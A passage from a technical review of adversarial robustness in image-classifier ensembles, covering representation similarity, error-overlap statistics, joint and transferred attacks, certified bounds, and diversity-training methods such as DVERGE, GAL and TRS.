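The second row fits the formulas best, because PGD training and MART use the same search for perturbed pictures and TRADES doesn't. The third row rests on differences of a few tenths of a point. All three rows could be right, because a network's response to small changes, its insensitivity to large ones and its usefulness in a vote are different properties. But a developer can't yet use feature similarity to choose which losses to mix.

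### The 2025 re-examination

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the universality claim on more datasets and with more measures. Every robust network was trained with PGD under a limit ε on the L2 distance, so the study compares architectures, not losses. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet (including ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16), four on ImageNet100 (a subset with 100 classes) and seven on CIFAR-10. The values of ε were 0 (ordinary training), 0.25, 0.5, 1 and, except on CIFAR-10, 3. Each comparison paired two networks trained on the same data with the same ε.

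They measured the similarity of representations in four ways:

- Linear CKA, as above.
- Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one network's set of representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.
- Jaccard similarity, which finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number in common by the number of distinct neighbours. If five of the ten are shared, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
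- Representation topology divergence, which compares the topology of the two sets of representations.

The first two describe the overall arrangement of the pictures, and Jaccard similarity describes small neighbourhoods.

| As ε rises | ImageNet | ImageNet100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations of ordinary pictures | More alike | Significant trend only for Jaccard; similarity high throughout | Significant trend only for Jaccard; similarity lower |
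| Representations of inverted pictures | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The original claim therefore holds on ImageNet with every measure used, but not consistently on the other datasets. On inverted pictures, it holds for all three datasets. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks, where PGD training slightly lowered CKA on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but sharply raised STIR.

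Uneven training may have obscured the CIFAR-10 trend. With ordinary training, the largest network (Wide ResNet-50-4) reached only 82.5% accuracy, against 93.2% for the much smaller ResNet-18. At ε = 1, clean accuracies ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. Two networks that differ this much in accuracy would probably have different representations regardless of how robust training affects similarity.

### Why the predictions still differ

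Universal networks should also give the same answers. Klabunde and colleagues measured agreement, the share of pictures that two networks assign to the same class. They found that as robustness rises, agreement falls on ordinary pictures but rises on inverted ones.

Much of the fall in agreement could come from lower accuracy. ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet drops from 75.8% at ε = 0 to 62.8% at ε = 3. Two networks with those accuracies and independent errors would both be right on 57.5% of the pictures at ε = 0 and 39.5% at ε = 3, so agreement would fall even though the errors were no more independent. The gap between the most and least accurate ImageNet architectures also grows, from 8.1 to 16.6 percentage points, which lowers the highest possible agreement.

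Klabunde and colleagues show that agreement stays well below the maximum that the networks' accuracies allow, so it could be higher despite the gaps in accuracy. But they also report that agreement rises relative to the range that the accuracies allow. They consider the bottom of this range unrealistic because it assumes that two networks share as few correct answers as possible and never make the same mistake. The robust networks therefore disagree more often, but this is weak evidence that their errors are less correlated.

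Klabunde and colleagues tested whether differences in representation explain why the most robust ImageNet networks disagree. If they do, two networks should have less similar representations of the pictures they disagree on. By three of the four measures, the representations of these pictures were more similar. By the fourth, Jaccard, they were less similar, but the difference was less than one neighbour in ten.

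To test the final classification layer, Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a new linear layer trained on the standard ImageNet training set, keeping the rest of each network fixed. The new classifiers were less accurate on clean images and somewhat less robust, but they agreed with one another more than the originals did, and more than ordinary networks do. The exceptions were pairs with a ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the original final layers had probably not converged. However, the original layers learned from perturbed images and the new ones apparently learned from clean ones, so some of the extra agreement could come from that change.

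The robust loss also affects the features that reach the final layer. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied networks after 400 passes through the training data. With PGD training, the features of images from one class gather around a single point, and the ten class points spread out symmetrically, with about 96 degrees between any two, measured from their common centre. With TRADES at β = 6, this pattern is much weaker, although the network fits the training data equally well. The difference may be smaller if developers stop training early to preserve robustness.

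### Similar features and shared perturbations

An ensemble can benefit even if its members have identical features. Suppose two members reduce a picture to the same two numbers, (1, 1), and the attacker can move this point by a distance of at most 0.6. The first member's final layer classifies the picture correctly if the first number is above 0.5, and the second member's does so if the second number is above 0.5. The attacker can fool one member by lowering its number from 1 to 0.4. Fooling both requires lowering each number by at least 0.5, which moves the point by at least 0.71 and exceeds the limit. The attacker can therefore fool either member but not both at once, even though the CKA between them is 1.

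Disagreement between two ensemble members on clean pictures doesn't guarantee any benefit, because the same perturbations may still fool both. It can even help the attacker. In a vote of three, if one member already misclassifies the clean picture, the attacker may need to fool only one more.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023) address the question more directly in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, because they tested robust accuracy. They took two public CIFAR-10 networks with different robust training and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small linear connection. They trained only this connection, using perturbed pictures, and the combined network kept the original networks' clean accuracy and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. One robust network can therefore work with another's features. But the connection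 could adapt to both networks, so the result doesn't show that one perturbation would fool both.

Tests of whether adversarial examples transfer between networks more directly support the concern that robust training makes networks more alike. *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) links adversarial training to better transfer. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between adversarially trained networks, though with twice the usual perturbation budget.

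Newer robust models might be more alike than those of 2020. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with an image-generating diffusion model and found that the more robust classifiers tended to have features more like the diffusion model's. The paper acknowledges that better clean accuracy could explain this. Many of the best classifiers also trained on large numbers of synthetic images, and this shared training data could make them more alike whatever their loss. A mixed-loss ensemble of such models might gain less than the 2.4 points in the swap experiment, but nobody appears to have tested one.

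## How is the overlap of errors measured?

Two networks can have similar features without being vulnerable to the same perturbations. A more direct way to find out whether they fail together is to run both on the same pictures and count the errors. Suppose two models classify 1,000 pictures with these invented results:

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 right** | a = 400 | b = 150 | 550 |
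| **Model 1 wrong** | c = 100 | d = 350 | 450 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | N = 1,000 |

The models are 55% and 50% accurate, which is roughly how well adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models did under attack in 2020.

### Four statistics from one table

The disagreement rate is the share of pictures that exactly one model gets right, (b + c)/N = 0.25. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the same quantity and called it error inconsistency.

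The double-fault rate is the share that both get wrong, d/N = 0.35.

The correlation of errors is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same pictures:

$$\rho = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{125{,}000}{248{,}747} \approx 0.50$$

Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two independent models of the same accuracy would have:

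$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_o = \frac{a+d}{N} = 0.75, \qquad p_e = 0.55 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.50 = 0.50$$

Here kappa is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, so the models achieve half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

These versions treat all wrong answers alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys versions of disagreement and kappa that compare the predicted classes instead, and so don't need the correct labels. If the two models chose different wrong classes on 70 of the 350 pictures that both get wrong, their disagreement by this measure would be 0.32. Whether the wrong classes differ matters for a majority vote of three, because two wrong votes for different classes may only produce a tie.

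The double-fault rate is the most relevant of the four measures to a vote, and the others can be misleading. Suppose a weaker model replaces model 2 and makes the same errors plus 100 more, all on pictures that model 1 gets right.

| | Original model 2 | Weaker model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model 2 | 50% | 40% |
| Disagreement rate | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of errors | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.31 |
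| Double-fault rate | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The pair now looks more diverse by three of the statistics, but the two models still share 350 errors. If a third model joins them in a vote, the weaker model's extra errors can't improve the result and may worsen it, since the third model may make some of the same errors.

### How accuracy limits the statistics

If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, the double-fault rate D is at most the smaller of the two and at least e₁ + e₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). The disagreement rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2D, so the accuracies limit it as well. The table gives the possible ranges for the example and for a pair with 87% and 84% accuracy, about the accuracies of Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained and TRADES networks on clean images.

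| Statistic | Range at 55% and 50% | If independent | Range at 87% and 84% | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | 0 to 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of errors | −0.90 to 0.90 | 0 | −0.17 to 0.89 | 0 |
| Kappa | −0.90 to 0.90 | 0 | −0.17 to 0.88 | 0 |

A disagreement rate of 0.20 would be low for the first pair but fairly high for the second, so it is risky to compare raw disagreement across clean and perturbed pictures, or across strong and weak models. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues includes a version of disagreement rescaled to the range that the models' accuracies allow. On that scale, 0.20 becomes 0.17 for the first pair and 0.65 for the second. Correlation and kappa correct for chance agreement, but their limits still depend on accuracy. Two models with different accuracies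 can't reach 1, and two accurate models can't have strongly negative values.

### The table under attack

Under attack, the counts also depend on which perturbations the tester uses. Three choices are common, and each measures something different. The counts in the last column are invented, and the first is the d = 350 from the example.

| Perturbations | Question | Pictures both models get wrong |
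|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | On which pictures can an attacker fool each model separately? | 350 |
| Made for model 1, then tried on model 2 | How often does an attack on model 1 also work on model 2? | 200 |
| Aimed at both models | On which pictures can a single perturbation fool both? | 300 |

Only a search aimed at both models estimates joint vulnerability. In the notation used earlier, V₁ and V₂ are the sets of permitted perturbations that break each model on a picture. The models' own perturbations only reveal whether both sets are non-empty. A transferred perturbation is one element of V₁, and the test is whether it happens to be in V₂ too. The joint search looks anywhere in the overlap. If every search were perfect, the counts would satisfy

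$$\text{transferred} \;\le\; \text{joint} \;\le\; \text{separate}$$

Real searches miss some perturbations, so the joint count is a lower bound. A tester can improve it by adding any picture on which a transferred perturbation fooled both models.

With a joint search, the rest of the two-by-two table stops being useful. The attacker tries to put as many pictures as possible into the cell where both models are wrong, so disagreement and kappa partly describe the attack. Dividing the joint count by the separate count is more informative. In the example this gives 300/350, or 86%, and the attacker can fool each model separately but not both at once on the remaining 50 pictures.

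Joint vulnerability can be high even if attacks on one model don't transfer to the other. Suppose a picture has two pixel values, both starting at 0, and the attacker may change each by up to 1. Model 1 is wrong once the first value passes 0.8, and model 2 is wrong once the second does. A PGD attack on model 1 that starts from the original picture moves only the first value and ends at (1, 0), where model 2 is still right. The same attack on model 2 ends at (0, 1), where model 1 is still right. But both models are wrong at (1, 1), which the attacker is allowed to use because the limit applies to each pixel separately.

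Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, describe the opposite case, a point that one classifier gets wrong if the attacker moves it left and another gets wrong if the attacker moves it right. Each classifier is vulnerable, but no single perturbation fools both. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether one perturbation of limited size can fool every member at once, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. The proof starts from a similar result for single networks, so the difficulty is not specific to ensembles. They give an exact method, but they tested it on two-class classifiers for handwritten digits and traffic signs. For larger networks, testers generally have to rely on a search or a looser bound.

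### Certified bounds on joint robustness

An attack can show that models are jointly vulnerable, but showing that they aren't requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in S makes a model give a wrong answer on a given picture. A certificate for either of two models proves that no perturbation in S can fool both on that picture. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* uses this to bound joint vulnerability from above. For a majority vote, the same approach requires certificates for more than half of the members.

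The bound is loose because it omits the case that makes voting worthwhile, in which the attacker can fool each member but only with different perturbations. The certification method can also fail to certify a robust model.

The paper gets a tighter bound by averaging the members' outputs and certifying the average as if it came from a single network. If the average gives the correct class a higher score than some wrong class u, at least one member must do so too, which means the members can't all predict u. A certificate for the average therefore proves that no perturbation makes every member give the same wrong answer.

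The experiments used MNIST digits and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1. Most ensemble members were trained for robustness only on certain digits.

| Ensemble | Certified through single members | Certified through the average |
|---|---|---|
| One model, robust on all digits | 72.7% | – |
| Two models, even and odd digits | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Two models, similar-looking digits grouped | 77.3% | 78.1% |
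| Five models, two digits each | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Ten models, one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% |

For the better pair, at most 22.7% of the test digits are jointly vulnerable, and at most 21.9% can be perturbed so that both models give the same wrong answer. These bounds are guaranteed, unlike results measured with PGD. But an ensemble that requires all its members to agree gives no label when they don't, and the certificates don't rule out an attack that makes them disagree.

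When the five specialists were certified separately, almost none of the test digits had certificates from a majority, that is, from at least three of them, probably because of how the specialists were trained. The specialist for 0 and 5 had certificates for 88.0% of those digits but for only 16.7% of all digits, so it was almost never certified outside its speciality. A typical digit would therefore have a certificate from only one of the five members.

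The averaging argument could also give a better bound for a vote of three. If the average of each of the three pairs has a certificate on a picture, no two members can agree on a wrong class there, so the attacker can at most produce a tie. However, according to the paper, its methods don't yet scale beyond tiny models, which would rule out the CIFAR-10 networks in the swap experiment.

### Diversity in the wrong classes

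To train diverse members, researchers needed a measure of diversity that they could put into a loss. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed ADP, which measures how differently the members spread probability over the wrong classes. They chose this over differences in errors because modern networks make few errors on their training images, so rewarding different errors would mainly make the members less accurate.

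For a picture with correct label y, the calculation removes the probability of y from each member's output and rescales what is left to length 1. These vectors become the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^{\top} M)$$

The measure is the squared volume that the vectors span. It ranges from 0, when two of the vectors are identical, to 1, when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. For two members it equals 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors.

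Suppose the correct class is "cat", the wrong classes are "dog", "frog" and "ship", and two members each give "cat" a probability of 0.7.

| Member 1 (dog, frog, ship) | Member 2 (dog, frog, ship) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0.15, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 1 |

Both members can stay fully accurate while their diversity is 1. A diversity of 1 is meant to make a perturbation that pushes member 1 towards "dog" less likely to push member 2 there too.

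ED has serious gaps as a measure of joint vulnerability. It describes the members' outputs on one picture, usually unperturbed, and doesn't involve the perturbation set. One perturbation could make member 1 classify the picture as "dog" and member 2 classify it as "frog", so both would fail despite a diversity of 1. The rescaling also discards confidence, so two members that give "cat" a probability of 0.999 can have the same diversity as two that give it 0.7.

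Pang and colleagues found that perturbations transferred less between ADP members than between members with ordinary training. But in a later test under a stronger attack, reported in the paper that introduced DVERGE, 60–70% of successful perturbations still transferred between ADP members.

### Loss on exchanged perturbations

DVERGE measures diversity with perturbed pictures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, calculate it for two members as follows:

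1. Draw a target picture x with label y, say a cat, and an unrelated source picture, say a ship.
2. Perturb the ship, within a fixed limit, until one hidden layer of member i responds to it as nearly as possible as it does to the cat. Call the result x′ᵢ. It still looks like a ship to a person.
3. Show x′ᵢ to member j and compute the cross-entropy loss for the label "cat".
4. Do the same with the members' roles reversed, and average over many pictures and layers.

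In symbols,

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{f_i}(x'_j, y) + L_{f_j}(x'_i, y)\right]$$

If member j also predicts "cat", with a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If that probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A high loss therefore means that the perturbation made for one member didn't have the intended effect on the other.

A high d doesn't mean that the other member was right, because member j could classify the ship as a frog and the loss for "cat" would be just as high. The measure also has no upper limit, so training that maximised it could diverge. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use d only to track diversity, and train each member to assign the true label, here "ship", to the perturbed pictures made for the other members. With three members, they limit perturbations to 0.07 instead of the usual 0.03, so d covers larger perturbations than the attacker is normally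 allowed.

They also measured transfer directly, at the usual limit on perturbation size. They took 1,000 test pictures that all the members classified correctly, ran a 50-step PGD attack on each member, and tried the successful perturbations on the others. Only 3–6% transferred between DVERGE members, but more than 80% transferred between two of the three members trained with GAL, the method that penalises aligned gradients. As DVERGE training went on, d rose and transfer fell, so the two measures were at least consistent.

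DVERGE members were highly vulnerable to joint attacks. The ARC attack from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* fooled an average of about 2.6 of the three members, so more than three quarters of its perturbations must have fooled at least two. A tester who measured only transfer would have missed most of this overlap.

### Transfer between near-equally accurate models

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers transfer between models in a Rashomon set, which contains all the models of some type whose performance is close to the best. If an attacker learns to fool the model in use, the model's operator could switch to another from the set, but this works only if the attack doesn't transfer to the new model.

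The paper relates transfer to disagreement with a simple inequality. Let S′ be a set of perturbed inputs made to fool model 1, and let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates on S′. Then

$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; \text{share of } S' \text{ on which the two models disagree}$$

This is the lower limit on disagreement from the table of ranges, applied to perturbed inputs. If model 1 is wrong on 90% of S′ and the models disagree on 10% of it, model 2 must be wrong on at least 80%. Disagreement is therefore necessary for model 2 to do much better, but it isn't sufficient, because the models could give different wrong answers.

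The experiments used sparse decision trees, which classify an input with a few yes-or-no tests. These trees are simple enough that the researchers could list every permitted perturbation that makes the best tree misclassify an input. They then ran the other trees in the Rashomon set on these perturbed inputs. Trees whose predictions differed more often from the best tree's on clean data tended to be more accurate on the perturbed data, and the most robust trees were far from the best tree by this measure.

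This supports using clean disagreement as a rough guide to transfer, at least for decision trees. Robustly trained image networks may behave differently, since an attacker can slightly change far more of their input features. Average accuracy on the perturbed inputs understates joint vulnerability. If a second tree is right on nine of the ten perturbations that fool the best tree on some input, it scores 90%, but the attacker can still fool both trees with the tenth. The paper reports that switching models remains feasible for decision trees even if the attacker targets several at once, and argues that attacks on many diverse models require a lot of computation and may not always exist.

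### Choosing a trio with one score

A developer with several robust models needs to know which of them to combine. Devvrit and colleagues had seven defences, the five similar ones from their comparison of sums and votes plus PGD training and TRADES-AWP. Seven models make 35 different trios. Attacking every trio separately is expensive, so they designed a score that predicts which trio will make the most robust vote:

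1. Pick about 4,500 pictures at random and divide them equally among the seven models, which gives each about 640.
2. Attack each picture using only the model it was assigned to.
3. Run all seven models on all the perturbed pictures and record which answers are correct.
4. For each of the 35 trios, count the pictures that at least two of its three members classify correctly. This count is the trio's score.

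The developer attacks seven single models instead of 35 trios. Devvrit and colleagues count seven attacks per picture, but their procedure attacks each picture only once, so the total is about 4,500 attacks instead of the 157,500 needed to attack every trio. Scoring the trios afterwards only requires counting the models' existing answers.

To test the score, they also attacked all 35 trios directly and used Kendall's tau to compare the ranking by score with the ranking by robust accuracy. Tau is the share of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over three runs with different random pictures, tau was 0.53 for the AutoAttack version of their weakest-member attack and 0.50 for the FAB version. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the score orders three out of four pairs of trios correctly, compared with half for guessing.

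In all three runs, the best trio was among the three with the highest scores. For a random ranking, the chance of this in a single run would be 3 in 35, or about 9%. The three runs used the same seven trained models, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent successes. Still, the result suggests that a developer could score all the trios, attack only the top three and keep the best.

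The score depends on both the members' strength and their diversity. Suppose an attack on one member of a trio succeeds on 42% of its pictures, and at least one other member is also wrong on 80% of those. If the other members are right on the remaining pictures, the vote fails on 33.6% of them all. In a second trio, the attack succeeds on 50% of the pictures, but another member is also wrong on only 67% of those, so the vote fails on 33.5%. The two trios score about the same, although the first has stronger members and the second has members that fail together less often. A high score therefore isn't evidence of diversity, though the score is still fine for choosing an ensemble, since robust accuracy depends on both strength and diversity.

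A score could work fairly well by favouring strong members and ignoring diversity. TRADES-AWP was about 3 points more robust than any other model in the pool, and it appears in 15 of the 35 trios. Devvrit and colleagues don't compare their score with a ranking by the members' average robust accuracy, which would have been a useful baseline, but their published figures allow part of that comparison. The best trio consisted of PGD training, TRADES-AWP and PGD training with hypersphere embedding. It included the weakest of the seven models and ranks 23rd out of 35 by average robust accuracy. The score still put this trio in the top three every time, so the score must reflect something besides the members' individual strength.

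The score's main weakness is that it relies on transferred perturbations. For any trio, only three sevenths of the pictures carry perturbations made for one of its members. The rest carry perturbations made for models outside the trio, so a trio's score depends on which other models are in the pool. No perturbation is made against two members at once, so the score could badly overrate a trio of DVERGE-like models, which resist each other's perturbations but not a joint attack.

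Attacking pairs would avoid this problem, since a vote of three fails, ties aside, only where some pair of its members is jointly vulnerable. A developer could run a joint attack on each of the 21 pairs, list the pictures on which it succeeds, and estimate the robust accuracy of any trio by combining the lists for its three pairs. The success rates alone would not be enough, because if each pair is jointly vulnerable on 30% of the pictures, the vote could fail on between 30% and 90% of them. Attacking pairs instead of trios would reduce the number of joint attacks per picture from 35 to 21 with seven models, and from 1,140 to 190 with 20 models.

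## How are differences in gradients and loss surfaces measured?

A tester has to attack every model or pair of models to count shared errors. Comparing gradients takes much less computation, because one calculation per picture shows which small changes raise a model's loss fastest. Many designers of diverse ensembles have therefore measured diversity by the angle between two models' gradients.

### The angle between two gradients

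Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two models' losses with respect to the pixel values of the same picture. The cosine of the angle θ between them is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert_2\,\lVert g_2\rVert_2}$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The same formula can compare two finished perturbations.

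A small perturbation δ raises model i's loss by about g_i · δ, where g_i is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input image. If an attacker limited to an L2 distance of ε moves the image that far along g₁, model 1's loss rises by about ε‖g₁‖ and model 2's by about ε‖g₂‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. When cos θ is 0.9, this perturbation raises model 2's loss 90% as much as one of the same size along g₂ would. When cos θ is 0, it has no effect on model 2's loss, to a first approximation.

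That describes transfer, but an attacker who knows both models can aim between them. The direction halfway between the two gradients raises each loss by √((1 + cos θ)/2) of the possible maximum:

| Cosine | Effect on model 2 of attacking model 1 | Effect on each model of aiming halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |
| −0.5 | −50% | 50% |
| −1 | −100% | 0% |

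Orthogonal gradients stop an attack on one model from transferring to the other, but an attack on both models together keeps 71% of its strength. Orthogonality can offer even less protection if the limit on the perturbation applies to each pixel separately, as with the two models that each depended on a different pixel value.

### GAL

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, turned the cosine into a training penalty. For an ensemble of N members, they start from coherence, the highest cosine between any two members' gradients. A maximum isn't a smooth function, which slows training, so they replace it with a smooth approximation called the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

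$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{1 \le a < b \le N} \exp\left(\cos(g_a, g_b)\right)$$

The exponential gives extra weight to the most aligned pairs. Three members with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0 have a GAL of 1.50, while three members with pairwise cosines of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 have a GAL of 1.40, although the average cosine is the same. The training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus a multiple of GAL.

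Kariyappa and Qureshi consider −1 the ideal cosine between two members' gradients. Three gradients can't all be opposite to one another, and the lowest cosine that all three pairs can share is −0.5. By the halfway formula, an attacker can then still raise any two members' losses at half strength, and two wrong members are enough to defeat a vote of three.

GAL was meant for attackers who have no access to the ensemble and must compute perturbations on a substitute model. Reducing transfer is the right goal in that case, but not when attacks target the ensemble directly. Such attacks left GAL ensembles with almost no robust accuracy at ε = 0.03.

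Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022) apply the same formula to saliency maps in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*. A saliency map is the gradient of the model's output for the correct class, and it shows which pixels most affect that output. They present the measure as different from GAL because it doesn't depend on the loss. But the two measures are identical if the output is a probability p_y and GAL uses cross-entropy. The gradient of −log p_y is the saliency map divided by −p_y, and rescaling and reversing both members' vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged. The measures can differ if the output is a logit.

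### Why TRS also needs smooth models

A gradient describes the loss only near one picture. *TRS* (2021) argues that low alignment limits transfer only if the gradients don't change too quickly as the picture moves. The paper calls a model smooth if, for some fixed σ and any two inputs x and x′,

$$\lVert \nabla_x L(x, y) - \nabla_x L(x', y)\rVert_2 \le \sigma\,\lVert x - x'\rVert_2$$

A smaller σ means a smoother model, and σ = 0 means that the loss is linear in the input.

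Two models can be fooled by the same perturbations even when their decision boundaries are at right angles. Suppose one boundary in a plane zigzags around a horizontal line with slopes of +1 and −1, and the other is its mirror image in that line. One rises wherever the other falls, so they are at right angles almost everywhere. But if both stay within 0.01 of the line, any perturbation that moves the input clearly across the line fools both models.

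The paper proves an upper bound on the probability that one targeted perturbation, of L2 length at most ε, makes two models give the same chosen wrong answer:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1 + \bar{S})/2}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean pictures, ℓ_min is the lowest loss either model has for the chosen wrong class on a clean picture, B is the largest gradient length, and S̄ is the highest cosine on any input. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive. The square root is the same halfway formula as before.

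With the invented values ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ_min = 4 and εB = 1, the bound is:

| | Smoother (σε² = 0.5) | Less smooth (σε² = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients aligned everywhere (S̄ = 1) | 13% | 40% |
| Highest cosine 0 (S̄ = 0) | 11% | 25% |

In this example, smoothness matters more than alignment. But the bound also falls when B or σ shrinks, even if the two models are identical, because small, steady gradients make each model harder to fool. The bound therefore reflects each model's robustness as well as the diversity between them. It also uses the highest cosine similarity over all inputs, whereas experiments usually report an average, so a low average doesn't guarantee a low bound.

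The paper's lower bound on transfer rises with the lowest cosine between the models' gradients on any input, and is tighter for smoother models. The cosine is therefore more informative for smooth models, which will share many perturbations if their gradients are well aligned and fewer if their gradients are orthogonal.

The TRS training penalty has two parts. One is the absolute value of the cosine between the models' gradients, which is lowest at 0. The paper aims for 0 rather than −1 because opposite gradients would make the models contradict each other instead of merely differing. The other part penalises the length of the gradients at the point where they are longest, found by searching a small region around each picture. With the cosine part alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0% under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 0.01, compared with 50.5% for both parts together. This comparison shows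 that the cosine part is not enough by itself, but not how much it adds once the models are smooth.

### The angles between robust models

Devvrit and colleagues used angles to test whether models trained with different robust losses have different decision boundaries. They trained two models with each of five defences, attacked every model separately, and averaged the cosine between the perturbations for each pair of models. Some of their results are:

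| Pair of models | PGD attack on cross-entropy | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, TRADES | 0.485 | 0.390 |
| MART, MART | 0.477 | 0.395 |
| PGD training with hypersphere embedding, twice | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| TRADES, MART | 0.365 | 0.287 |
| MART, PGD training | 0.203 | 0.179 |
| TRADES, PGD training | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PGD training, PGD training | 0.240 | 0.197 |

If both perturbations changed every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, a cosine of 0.485 would mean that they shift 74% of the values in the same direction, and a cosine of 0.20 would mean 60%. Two unrelated perturbations would shift about 50% of the values in the same direction.

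Devvrit and colleagues read these figures as support for their idea, because models trained with the same loss are more alike than models trained with different losses. That is true within each row of their full table, but two PGD-trained models score only 0.24, barely above the 0.20 for TRADES with PGD training and far below the 0.365 for TRADES with MART. Much of the low similarity between models trained with different losses must come from PGD-trained models being unlike any other model, including one another.

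A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose each perturbation has a part typical of the training method and a part specific to the individual model. If TRADES and PGD training had the same typical part, the cosine between their perturbations would be about √(0.485 × 0.240) = 0.34. The measured value is 0.20, so about half of the drop from 0.485 comes from the inconsistency of PGD-trained models and half from a real difference between the methods. The C&W figures also give an even split. For TRADES and MART, nearly all of the drop to 0.365 comes from the difference between the methods, since both are about equally consistent.

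The gains from voting also vary with the angles. The next table gives the cosine averaged over the three pairs in each trio, using the PGD attack. Its last column gives the gain, which is the vote's accuracy minus the middle member's, using the lowest accuracy under the weaker attacks. This gain would be zero if each member's breakable pictures were also breakable for every less accurate member.

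| Majority vote of | Average cosine | Gain over middle member (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES × 3 | 0.485 | 3.2 |
| MART × 3 | 0.477 | 2.9 |
| TRADES × 2, MART | 0.405 | 3.8 |
| MART × 2, TRADES | 0.402 | 3.3 |
| TRADES × 2, PGD training | 0.295 | 4.2 |
| MART × 2, PGD training | 0.294 | 3.6 |
| PGD training, MART, TRADES | 0.256 | 5.7 |
| PGD training × 3 | 0.240 | 5.1 |

Trios with lower cosines mostly gain more, so the cosine seems to be a useful guide for these models. But a trio of PGD-trained models fits the pattern as well as the mixed trios do, even though all three were trained with the same loss. Using different losses is therefore not the only way to get a low cosine and a larger gain. The eight rows are weaker evidence for the pattern than they appear, because the trios use only three kinds of model and weaker attacks tend to make mixed ensembles look more robust than they are.

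The low score for two PGD-trained models could also come from rougher loss surfaces, perhaps because the models trained for too long. On a rougher surface, even two attacks on the same model from different random starts might end at different peaks and produce perturbations with a low cosine. The table doesn't include this same-model comparison as a control. The inner search in PGD training is probably not the cause by itself, since PGD training with hypersphere embedding scores 0.49.

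### What other loss-surface measures would add

Devvrit and colleagues write that a vote improves robustness when the members' loss landscapes are diverse enough. Their only direct measurement of this diversity is the angles, which they call "some metric, if not the perfect metric". An angle compares two directions but doesn't show how far the attacker must go or what lies between them.

A plot could show how two models differ in both gradients and loss surfaces. The tester picks two directions, such as the perturbations that fool model 1 and model 2, and computes both models' losses across the grid they span. If the regions where the models are wrong overlap within the perturbation set, a single perturbation can fool both. If they don't overlap, a perturbation outside the plot might still fool both, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the plot covers only two directions.

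Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the picture changes, so it shows how much the angle between two models' gradients at the clean picture can be trusted. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes curvature fully, but it has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 picture. A check that takes less computation is to compare a single model's gradients at the clean and perturbed pictures. If they point in different directions, a low cosine between two models' gradients is weak evidence that their boundaries differ.

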